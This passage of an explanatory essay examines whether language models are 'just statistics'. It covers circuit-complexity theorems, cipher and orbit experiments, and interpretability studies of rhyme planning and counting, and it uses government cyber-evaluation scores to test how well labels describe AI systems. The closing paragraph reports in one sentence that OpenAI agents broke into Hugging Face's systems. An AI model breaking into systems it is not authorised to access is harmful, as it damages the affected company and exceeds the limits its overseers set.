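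The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable weights. 1Cademy's *Potential Flaws with Universal Approximation Theorem* explains that training may never reach the right weights, or may settle on a different function that fits the examples too closely. Similarly, according to *Breaking Through*, from the same lecture notes, networks with a hidden layer could already solve the XOR problem in 1969, but nobody had a broadly effective way to train them.

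Universality is not a sign of intelligence either. Cybenko compared his result to Fourier series, which approximate functions by adding up sine waves. His theorem refutes the claim that no network of weighted sums and a simple nonlinearity, however large, could represent a given continuous function. It gives no reason to think that a particular chatbot represents that function. Cybenko also showed that a network can classify inputs with an arbitrarily small share of errors, but his result doesn't guarantee where those errors fall. In a safety system, a few errors on the wrong inputs could matter a great deal.

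### What a transformer can do in one pass

Cybenko's networks take a fixed number of inputs, but texts vary in length. Researchers therefore study how the length of a text affects which problems a language model can solve. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results for transformers.

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector. In each layer, a procedure called attention multiplies every vector by learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. It then computes a score for each pair of tokens, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of a key. A function called softmax divides exp(sᵢⱼ) by the sum of the exponentials of all of token i's scores, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The layer adds up the values in these proportions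 and passes the result through a small network like the one for XOR. Because queries and keys both depend on the text, doubling the vectors they are computed from would quadruple the scores, while multiplying by a fixed matrix would only double them, so the multiplication of queries by keys can't be reduced to one fixed matrix.

A transformer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, which makes it fast to train. But the number of layers is fixed, so a longer text adds work within each layer but no more steps in a row. This matters for problems such as finding the final order of five different cups after a long list of instructions, each of which swaps the cups in two positions. A person would go down the list and update the order after each swap. A parallel machine can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes one more round each time the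 list doubles in length. A list of 1,000 swaps takes about 10 rounds, and a list of a million takes about 20. A fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of rounds, so this method fails when the list is long enough.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. They proved that circuits of fixed depth can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one pass. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, and the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. Such circuits can solve a class of problems called TC⁰, which probably excludes the cups problem for lists of unlimited length, solving systems of linear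 equations, and checking whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets.

These exclusions are only probable because they depend on conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input's length. According to *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), a proof that a given problem lies outside TC⁰ would immediately establish a limit on what these transformers can compute.

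Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that the model stores each number with a precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. For a text of 256,000 tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 18, close to the 16 or 32 bits that they give as typical of real models. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the precision stays constant while the text grows without limit, the model is weaker still and falls into AC⁰, a class of circuits without majority gates. Such a model, answering in one pass, cannot correctly determine for strings of every length whether most of the digits are 1, and this limit doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

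These limits concern exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve short cases perfectly or get most of the long ones right. Citing these limits is a much better objection than "it's just matrix multiplication", because it is about something the architecture probably prevents. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, which might be a weakness of building ever larger models.

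### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their setup no longer applies when a model uses its own earlier output, as chatbots do whenever they write more than one token. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they studied what happens when a model writes intermediate steps before its answer.

In the cups problem, the model can write down the new order after every swap. Each step then depends only on the latest order and the next instruction, so a few layers can handle it. Merrill and Sabharwal used this method to show that a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cups have 120 states, one for each possible order.

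They extended the method to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which read and write symbols on a tape. Their transformer writes down every change to the tape. To find out what is at a given position, it looks up the most recent change there. The number of intermediate tokens determines how much the transformer can compute:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
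|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, and some harder problems |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The proofs of what written steps add use an idealized form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the selected tokens and ignores the others. They also slightly change how the transformer masks and rescales its vectors. Later work has removed some of these conditions. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that transformers with softmax attention, the kind used in practice, can simulate any Turing machine given unlimited steps. They also list a tighter bound for the second row, which places a logarithmic number of steps within TC⁰. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result by Li and colleagues that models with finite precision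 and a fixed number of layers can use written steps to solve problems that would otherwise need more layers as the input grew.

The steps do not have to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews work on looped transformers, which pass their internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly, so their reasoning cannot be read as text. Saunshi and colleagues found that such a model can carry out any deterministic computation that written steps allow, using as many loops as there would be written steps.

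With enough steps, a transformer can in principle run any algorithm that an ordinary computer can. The limits on what it can compute in one pass are therefore little reassurance if it can take more steps, and "it's just matrix multiplication" is about as reassuring as "it's just a computer program". Some tasks probably remain out of reach, such as solving every large planning problem quickly and exactly. But people and existing software can't do that either, and they can still cause harm.

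These results also have practical limits. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer for the number of steps in the last row would probably be infeasible. They also stress that training may never find weights that use the steps well, even if such weights exist.

### What "statistics" leaves open

What makes a language model "statistics" is that training lowers its average cross-entropy loss on real text, to which each token contributes −log of the probability the model gave it. Let p(t) be the true probability that token t comes next in a given context, and q(t) the model's probability for it. The expected loss in that context has two parts:

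−Σ p(t) log q(t) = −Σ p(t) log p(t) + Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)).

The first term on the right measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The second is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards those of whatever process produced the text. The formula does not specify how the model should compute them. Counting which words follow which would lower the loss somewhat, but a better method would lower it further.

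Suppose a model has to predict each move in a game between two strong chess programs, with each move treated as one token. In a position with 30 legal moves, a model that knows only the rules can do no better than give each move a probability of 1/30, for a loss of about 3.4. A model that gives the actual move a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. By the middle of a game, the position has often never occurred before, so the model can't rely on a record of what players did in it. The programs chose their moves by calculating what might follow. To predict those moves reliably in new positions, the model has to do a similar calculation or find another one that gives the same answers. If the players were weak, it would have to predict their blunders.

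Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, has argued more generally, as Pietsch reports it, that predicting the next word drives a model to discover the hidden laws that generated the text. The chess example shows that discovering such laws can be the best way to lower the loss, but a low loss does not prove that a given model has discovered them.

One reason is that the loss is an average. If chess moves make up one token in 10,000, cutting the loss on them from 3.4 to 0.1 lowers the overall loss by only 0.00033, so a model could have an excellent average and still play chess badly. Pietsch also describes how the loss falls regularly, roughly as a power of the model's size, the amount of data and the computing resources used. Engineers can use this pattern to forecast a larger model's average loss, but they can't tell from that average which abilities the model will gain.

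A model may also predict chess moves without calculating ahead. Millière and Buckner remark that plausible-looking chess moves are not very mysterious if the training data contains thousands of games. The model may have memorized common openings, or learned rules of thumb, for example that a player who has just lost a piece often recaptures on the same square. Testing it on new games would expose simple memorization, but the rule of thumb would often work there too.

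A perfect score on the training examples may not show which function a network has learned. Suppose someone trains the small network from the XOR example on only three inputs, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both h₁ − 2h₂ and h₁ − h₂ give the correct answer on all three. The first computes XOR and the second computes "or", and these functions differ only on (1, 1), which is not in the training data.

### What theorems can and cannot settle

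A theorem about an architecture, unlike experiments on existing models, applies to every possible set of weights, including those of models that nobody has trained yet. For example, no amount of data will enable a single-layer perceptron to compute XOR.

The existing limits on transformers, however, concern precisely defined problems, such as tracking swaps or solving equations. As Flake noted, people can define harmful text only by example, so it is not yet defined precisely enough for a theorem to rule it out.

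Theorems about what an architecture can compute also do not show which computation a particular trained model performs. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating the formal results to the behaviour of real models is a central challenge for the field. To find out what a model computes, researchers have to examine its internal workings or test it on inputs for which the possible computations give different outputs. For example, the input (1, 1) distinguishes XOR, which outputs 0, from "or", which outputs 1.

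## Experiments on what the statistics inside models do

Researchers can test the claim that a language model is "just statistics" by working out what would follow if it were true. If a model picks its words mainly by how common they are in the text it learned from, it should do worse when the right answer is unusual text, even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer. Researchers at Princeton University tested that prediction in 2023. Others have since examined the activity inside trained models, and several of their findings do not fit the idea that a model only matches surface patterns in text.

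### Ciphers and improbable answers

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The decoding method is the same for every shift and message, so a person who can undo one shift can presumably undo any other.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this and ten other simple tasks in *Embers of Autoregression*. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is good English, and its first four words have the right number of letters. A shift of 13, which people in online forums use to hide spoilers,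 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12.

The researchers also varied how probable the answer was. They took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the probable sentences and 13 percent of the improbable ones. When the task was to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97 percent if the answer was a probable sentence and 53 percent if it was not.

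They had predicted this from Bayes' rule, which implies that

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is as text. Only one answer really fits, so the first factor would be enough to identify it if the model's estimate of the fit were perfect, which it isn't. If the model gives the right answer a fit of 0.6 and a wrong answer a fit of 0.1, and the wrong answer is ten times as common, the wrong answer wins by 1.0 to 0.6. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if models did this calculation, not that models actually do it.

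The hypothesis therefore predicted which of two equally complex tasks would produce more errors, not that the models would fail altogether. The paper explicitly limits its claim to "X is harder than Y". A shuffled sentence about dogs and jungles is very unlikely to appear in the training data, and nobody could guess it word for word, so GPT-4 must have been doing some decoding to get even 13 percent of such sentences right.

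OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem in writing before answering, so next-token prediction was no longer the only major influence on the model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that probability still affected o1's performance, though less than it had affected earlier models. o1 decoded 47 percent of the shift-cipher messages with the least probable answers and 92 percent of those with the most probable ones. It did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9 against 100 percent), but it wrote far more hidden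 reasoning to do so.

Later papers report similar results. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, do well on the familiar shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse on others. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026), Cheng, Griffiths and Snell gave small models from Google and Meta random strings of letters, which contain no evidence for any shift. Each model still favoured some shifts over others, and the pattern differed from model to model. All these models are much weaker than the best systems of 2026, so the results do not show how large the effect is now.

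### Orbits without gravity

A model might also be "just statistics" in the sense that it predicts well without having learned why its predictions hold. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of force that could also be used to solve other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

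They simulated planets moving around suns, which gave them 10 million sequences of positions, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems that were not in the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further on a related task, which was to give the force on a planet at each moment. Newton's law for this force is

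F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model already used masses and distances to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn the forces. Given 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

To find out what rule the model was following instead, they trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for the formula best fitting a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each of five random samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

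This is strong evidence for the sceptical side. Sutskever argued that predicting text leads a model to learn the laws behind it. This model's predictions were almost perfect, yet it behaved as if it had a collection of rules of thumb. But it was a single small model trained only on orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which takes up the same problem, notes that the reason for the failure remains unclear. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. The transformer's failure may therefore be due more to its starting assumptions than to learning from data as such.

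An earlier project, Othello-GPT, had provided evidence against the shallow reading. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and researchers could recover the board position from its internal activity using a probe, a simple program trained to read one fact from a model's internal numbers. A record of which move tends to follow which would not normally contain the position of every piece.

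Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 20 million Othello games and got a more mixed result. The networks' top choices were legal about 90 percent of the time. But when they trained one of the networks further to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, though the wrong board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network seemed to have kept the part of the position that mattered for predicting legal moves and lost some of the rest.

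### Rules for invented languages

Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others. Because people use the phrase in many ways, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) begins by stating a strong version that an experiment could refute. In this version, simple regularities in the training text, such as which symbols occur near each other, are enough to explain what a model writes. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) makes a similar claim, that transformers rely mainly on surface co-occurrence and fail to form consistent representations of the things a text is about.

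Zimmerman and colleagues described the rules of made-up languages to models and asked for text that followed them. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, and the instructions contained no examples, so a model that relied on familiar word patterns would tend to break them. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, collecting 50 outputs per rule from each. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Familiar patterns still strongly influenced the outputs, and performance varied widely between models. These are initial results from part of a larger set of rules.

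They concede that if a pattern can be as abstract as one likes, then everything a model does is pattern matching. The same is true of "statistics". If the word covers any procedure that training could produce, no experiment could show that a model does anything else, but calling a model statistics then no longer implies that it is limited. If the word refers only to surface regularities, it does imply a limit, but these results are evidence against describing models that way.

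### Reading activity and changing it

Behaviour alone often leaves it unclear how a model reached an answer, so some researchers look inside. A probe can show that a model's internal activity carries a piece of information, but not that the model uses it. The small XOR network described earlier can illustrate the difference. It had two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and the output was y = h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose someone adds a third unit, h₃, that always has the same value as h₂ but has a weight of zero in the output:

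y = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0h₃.

Both h₂ and h₃ are 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so a probe trained on either unit could detect with perfect accuracy whether both inputs are 1. When the input is (1, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and y is 0. Setting h₃ to 0 leaves y unchanged, but setting h₂ to 0 changes y from 0 to 2. Changing a unit's value in this way, called an intervention, shows that the network relies on h₂ and not h₃, which the probe can't show.

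*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) builds this into a philosophical account of when an internal state represents something. A street map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. For someone finding their way with it, the map represents the streets but not the ink, because what they do depends only on the information about the streets. On Yetman's account, a state represents something if it meets four conditions: it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it supports reliable behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A successful probe shows only that a state meets the first condition.

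A language model can also contain information without seeming to use it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied rhyming couplets in three families of openly available models (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3). In all three, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, and the signal was stronger in larger models. They then used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information. In the other models, it did not seem to help produce the rhyme.

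### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result of this kind. Researchers at Anthropic studied the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, to trace the steps between a prompt and an answer. A single unit in a language model often takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes its activity hard to interpret. So the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million "features". Few features are active at any one time, and many respond to something a person can recognize, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".

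For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how features raised or lowered one another as the answer was produced. The graph was only a hypothesis, because it came from a substitute that did not match the original model exactly. To test it, they turned groups of features up or down in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step of identifying the state therefore influenced the answer, although the graph also contained a shortcut around it. A memorized sentence linking Dallas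 with Austin would not by itself explain why swapping the state features produced California's capital.

For the rhyme, the researchers gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and let it write the next one. It wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", which later helped produce the final word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, since it produces one token at a time, and to combine rhyme and meaning only at the last word.

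The researchers tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and switching on a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. Making this change at the line break strongly affected the probability of the last word, but making it at any other token had no effect. They also concluded that the chosen ending influenced the words leading up to it. They call this planning, in the sense that activity representing a later word helps determine the words before it. Planning in this sense does not require the model to want anything.

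TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* described the finding as contrary to the conventional wisdom that models are "merely sophisticated autocomplete machines". The model still only produced one token at a time, much as a chess player makes one move at a time. The experiment contradicts the idea that a program working this way can't take account of anything beyond the next token.

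### Measuring a line of text

The line-break study that Alexander cites in his essay on next-token prediction concerns text broken into lines of limited width, as in old printed documents and some computer files. To continue such a text, a model has to predict when each line will end, though it receives tokens of different lengths and can't see the page. If lines can hold 50 characters and the current one already has 46, a ten-letter word must go on the next line.

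In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens in the current line. It represents the running total as a position along a curve in a space of several dimensions, with different features active on different stretches of the curve. The researchers compare these features to place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Parts of the attention mechanism then "twist" the curves so that the model can estimate how much room is left before the edge. The model compares that distance with the length of the next word and predicts either the word or a line break.

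The renaming objection is correct that all these steps are matrix multiplications and simple nonlinearities. Together they form a procedure for measuring text, which the model learned because the procedure lowered its prediction loss. The study explains the model's behaviour at Marr's middle level, which the description "it's just math" leaves out.

A learned procedure can also stop working. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tested more than 100 model variants on counting the repeated symbols in lists such as "a, a, a". The models counted exactly up to some limit and then failed abruptly. Beyond its limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often gave round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far from them. Letting models reason longer before answering made little difference to the limit and sometimes lowered it.

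Dai and Fan also looked inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which first miscounted at 27 items. Its internal activity contained a value that rose in step with the true count and stopped tracking it when the answers went wrong. When the researchers inserted activity from runs with a different count, the model's answer changed, so the activity was helping to produce the answer. They compare the mechanism to counting on fingers, which is exact until the fingers run out.

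Both sides can find support in these results. Up to the limit, the models' answers are exact, which guessing common numbers cannot explain. Beyond it, the models give numbers common in text, much as GPT-4 did in 2023 when it answered 30 for a string of 29 letters. Somebody who knew only that the models were statistical could have predicted the round numbers, but not the exact counts or where the counting would break down.

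### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), which looked for the part of a model's internal activity that the model could put into words. The paper borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. According to that theory, most of the brain's work happens automatically, but a small part becomes available for people to report, reason about and use in many different tasks.

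MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, which measures how a model's internal activity affects its later output, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. If a small increase in a pattern of activity usually makes the word "France" more likely later on, the lens associates that pattern with "France", even if the model is not about to write the word. The researchers call the patterns it finds the J-space.

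Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that a model can use the same J-space pattern for several tasks. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls higher-order functions. The lens picks out activity by its effect on words, so an effect on what the model reports is unsurprising. The selective loss of abilities is more informative, because general damage would probably have harmed the model's fluency too.

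The study does not show that Claude is conscious, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which explains the study and reproduces a small example on an open model, says the results do not show the absence of subjective experience either. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory. Their *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) describes several rounds of exchanges with one of the researchers, during which Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. Such scrutiny can improve a study, but it is not independent replication.

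### How far the findings reach

One objection is that researchers choose examples that work. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they found planned words in only about half of the poems. They call their published cases a biased sample. Even so, one well-tested exception is enough to refute the claim that models only match surface patterns. The exceptions do not show how often models do more than that, so models may still rely mostly on shallow patterns.

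Many of the models are also small or old by the standards of 2026, which weakens the evidence on both sides. The cipher results come from models as old as GPT-3.5, and the orbit model had only 109 million weights. Mechanisms may also differ between models for reasons other than size. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal follow-up to the line-break study, found that size alone did not determine how well a model predicted line breaks. A mechanism found in Claude 3.5 Haiku or a failure found in GPT-4 may therefore not be present in later models.

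Anthropic ran the rhyme, line-break and workspace studies on models it sells, so it has an interest in results that make them look sophisticated. Outsiders also cannot inspect the weights, which makes work on open models a useful check. *What's the plan?* (2026) compared several language models and found planning mechanisms similar to those in Anthropic's Haiku. Patching experiments by Ma and Rui, however, found that most of the models they tested contained rhyme information but did not rely on it. Apparently, some models other than Anthropic's plan ahead for a rhyme, but not all models do.

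These studies also don't show that models have a general understanding of the world. A model may represent Texas in a way that affects its answer about a capital and still be unreliable about distances between Texan towns. The orbit experiment shows how narrow a successful predictor can be. Defenders of models can reply that people also have patchy knowledge, and that a representation has to be accurate only where a task depends on it. Neither point is enough to predict how well a particular model will do on an unfamiliar task. In July, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that the scientific interpretation of AI "reasoning" was still unsettled, two months after an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

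Describing models as statistical is useful, because it led researchers to predict errors on rare tasks and improbable answers before they looked for them. The word "just" adds the claim that nothing else affects what a model writes. The experiments contradict that claim, because researchers changed a model's answer by changing a state, a rhyme or a count inside it.

None of these studies measured danger. The models decoded ciphers, wrote couplets and counted letters, without access to servers or bank accounts. A model that can plan a rhyme may be unable to plan a break-in, and one that never learned Newton's law may still do harm. The models' failures also matter for safety. For example, a hospital that relied on a model to count doses would need to know that the model could count exactly for weeks and then give a round number instead of the exact count for a longer list.

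## Testing descriptions against what systems have done

Researchers can test whether a model can break into a computer network by telling it to attack a practice network. People can also use the results to check a description of AI. If people who hear "autocomplete" expect the model to fail and it succeeds, the description has misled them, even if it is literally true.

The capability-equivalence test holds fixed what a system can do and changes only its name. A name is misleading if people who hear it expect the system to do more or less than it does.

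### How the test works

The test has four steps:

1. Specify the deployed system, including the version of the model, its tools, instructions, memory and permissions, and the amount of computing available to it.
2. List tasks on which somebody has measured how often that system succeeds.
3. Give listeners only the name, and ask how often they would expect such a system to succeed at each task.
4. Compare their answers with the measurements.

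For task i, let pᵢ be the measured success rate and qᵢ the average rate that listeners expect. Over n tasks, the average error is

E = (1/n) Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ), for i = 1 to n.

If E is positive, the name overstates what the system can do. If E is negative, the name understates it.

Listeners may have mistaken ideas about AI whatever name they hear, so the test also needs a second group who hear a different one. Subtracting one group's average error from the other's gives

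E(A) − E(B) = (1/n) Σ (qᵢ(A) − qᵢ(B)),

where A and B are the two names. The measured rates cancel out. An experiment on listeners can therefore show that one name raises expectations without anybody testing the system, but only the measured rates show which group was closer to the truth.

*Against LLM reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly judges the labels "pattern matcher", "look-up table" and "autocomplete" by what they lead readers to believe. It grants that each label is true in a sense, but lists beliefs the labels encourage, such as that models rely purely on rote memory or cannot make and carry out plans. The essay calls some of these beliefs false and others unproven, and recommends dropping the labels. It does not compare expectations with models' scores on individual tasks.

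The essay also describes a check for memorization, which the second step needs. Lewkowycz and colleagues further trained a Google language model on technical texts, after which it solved about half of a set of difficult math problems. To find out whether it had memorized the answers, they searched the training data for the 100 problems on which it did best and found none of them. The model did no worse when they changed the wording or the numbers, and its solutions resembled the official ones only where the answers were very short.

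### Which system to test

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains why the first step specifies a whole system and not just a training task. It separates four sets of things that people often confuse: the training task and the deployed system; everything a model might write and one sample of it; information in the weights, in the current text and in outside storage; and skill at tasks and agency. Six common misconceptions each blur at least one of these distinctions.

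| Misconception | What is true | What people wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete or stochastic parrots | Base models learn by predicting the next token | Later training and tools make no real difference |
| Models are the average of the internet | Training fits the patterns in a huge body of text | Bland answers are unavoidable |
| Models just memorize their training data | Models sometimes repeat it word for word | Every output is a copy |
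| Chatbots remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use, but a product may store data separately | A chatbot learns from every conversation, or keeps no data |
| Fine-tuning adds a removable filter to a neutral model | Some products do have separate filters | Anyone can undo the training at no cost |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Fluent text shows a mind, or the lack of a mind shows weakness |

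The first row covers most versions of the renaming objection. Lin accepts that "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism but objects to using it as a complete account of a system, because a model connected to tools can carry out a series of actions.

One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Those lower scores come from several models, so differences between models may also explain part of the gap. Another example comes closer to isolating the effect of outside information because it compares the same model with and without it. Adding search results to GPT-4's prompts improved its factual accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0 percent.

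How people work with a model can matter as much as its tools. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial using the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. Doctors working this way were right 82 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for doctors with conventional resources. "GPT-4 diagnoses patients" could therefore refer to at least three systems with different success rates.

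### A worked example

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers one version of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert-level tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". It also completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation involving the technology that runs industrial equipment.

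The measured rates in this table are real, but the expected rates are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Task | Measured | Expected from "autocomplete" (invented) | Expected from "superintelligence" (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level flag tasks | 73% | 5% | 100% |
| The Last Ones | 30% | 0% | 95% |
| Cooling Tower | 0% | 0% | 90% |

For "autocomplete", the errors are −68, −30 and 0, so E is about −33 percentage points. For "superintelligence", they are 27, 65 and 90, so E is about +61. With these numbers, "autocomplete" understates what the model can do, and "superintelligence" overstates it by more.

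That ranking depends on the list of tasks. Without Cooling Tower, E is −49 for "autocomplete" and +46 for "superintelligence", which makes "autocomplete" slightly worse. Someone could discredit either name by picking suitable tasks. The fairest way to prevent this is to agree on the list before anyone sees the scores, and to give more weight to the tasks that matter most for the harm under discussion.

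Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. Suppose a third name, "hacking assistant", led people to expect success rates of 33, 40 and 30 percent. The errors would be −40, +10 and +30, and E would be zero, although the listeners were wrong about every task. Averaging the errors without their signs gives about 27 points, which shows how far off the expectations were but not in which direction, so it makes sense to report both figures.

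Small samples are another reason for caution. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so a listener who expected 40 percent on The Last Ones might have been right, but an expectation of 5 percent on the flag tasks is much harder to defend.

### Low expectations and the cyber results

The Last Ones is a 32-step test that begins with exploring a network and ends with taking it over. AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all its attempts, including failed ones, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Until April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, a listener who still expected "autocomplete" to fail at them would have been badly wrong.

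Results can change even when a product keeps its name. AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones could be chance on its own, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. Averaged over the two simulations, Mythos Preview's measured success rate rose from 15 to 45 percent, which tripled the error of a prediction that it would always fail both.

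These figures may be too low, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. But the simulations were easier than real attacks in some ways, since no staff defended the network and the model lost nothing by setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, and that nobody can yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The results contradict a description of AI that leads people to expect it to fail against weakly defended networks.

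In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The blogger Simon Willison later wrote that, given the break-in, the strong security scores of OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra were unsurprising.

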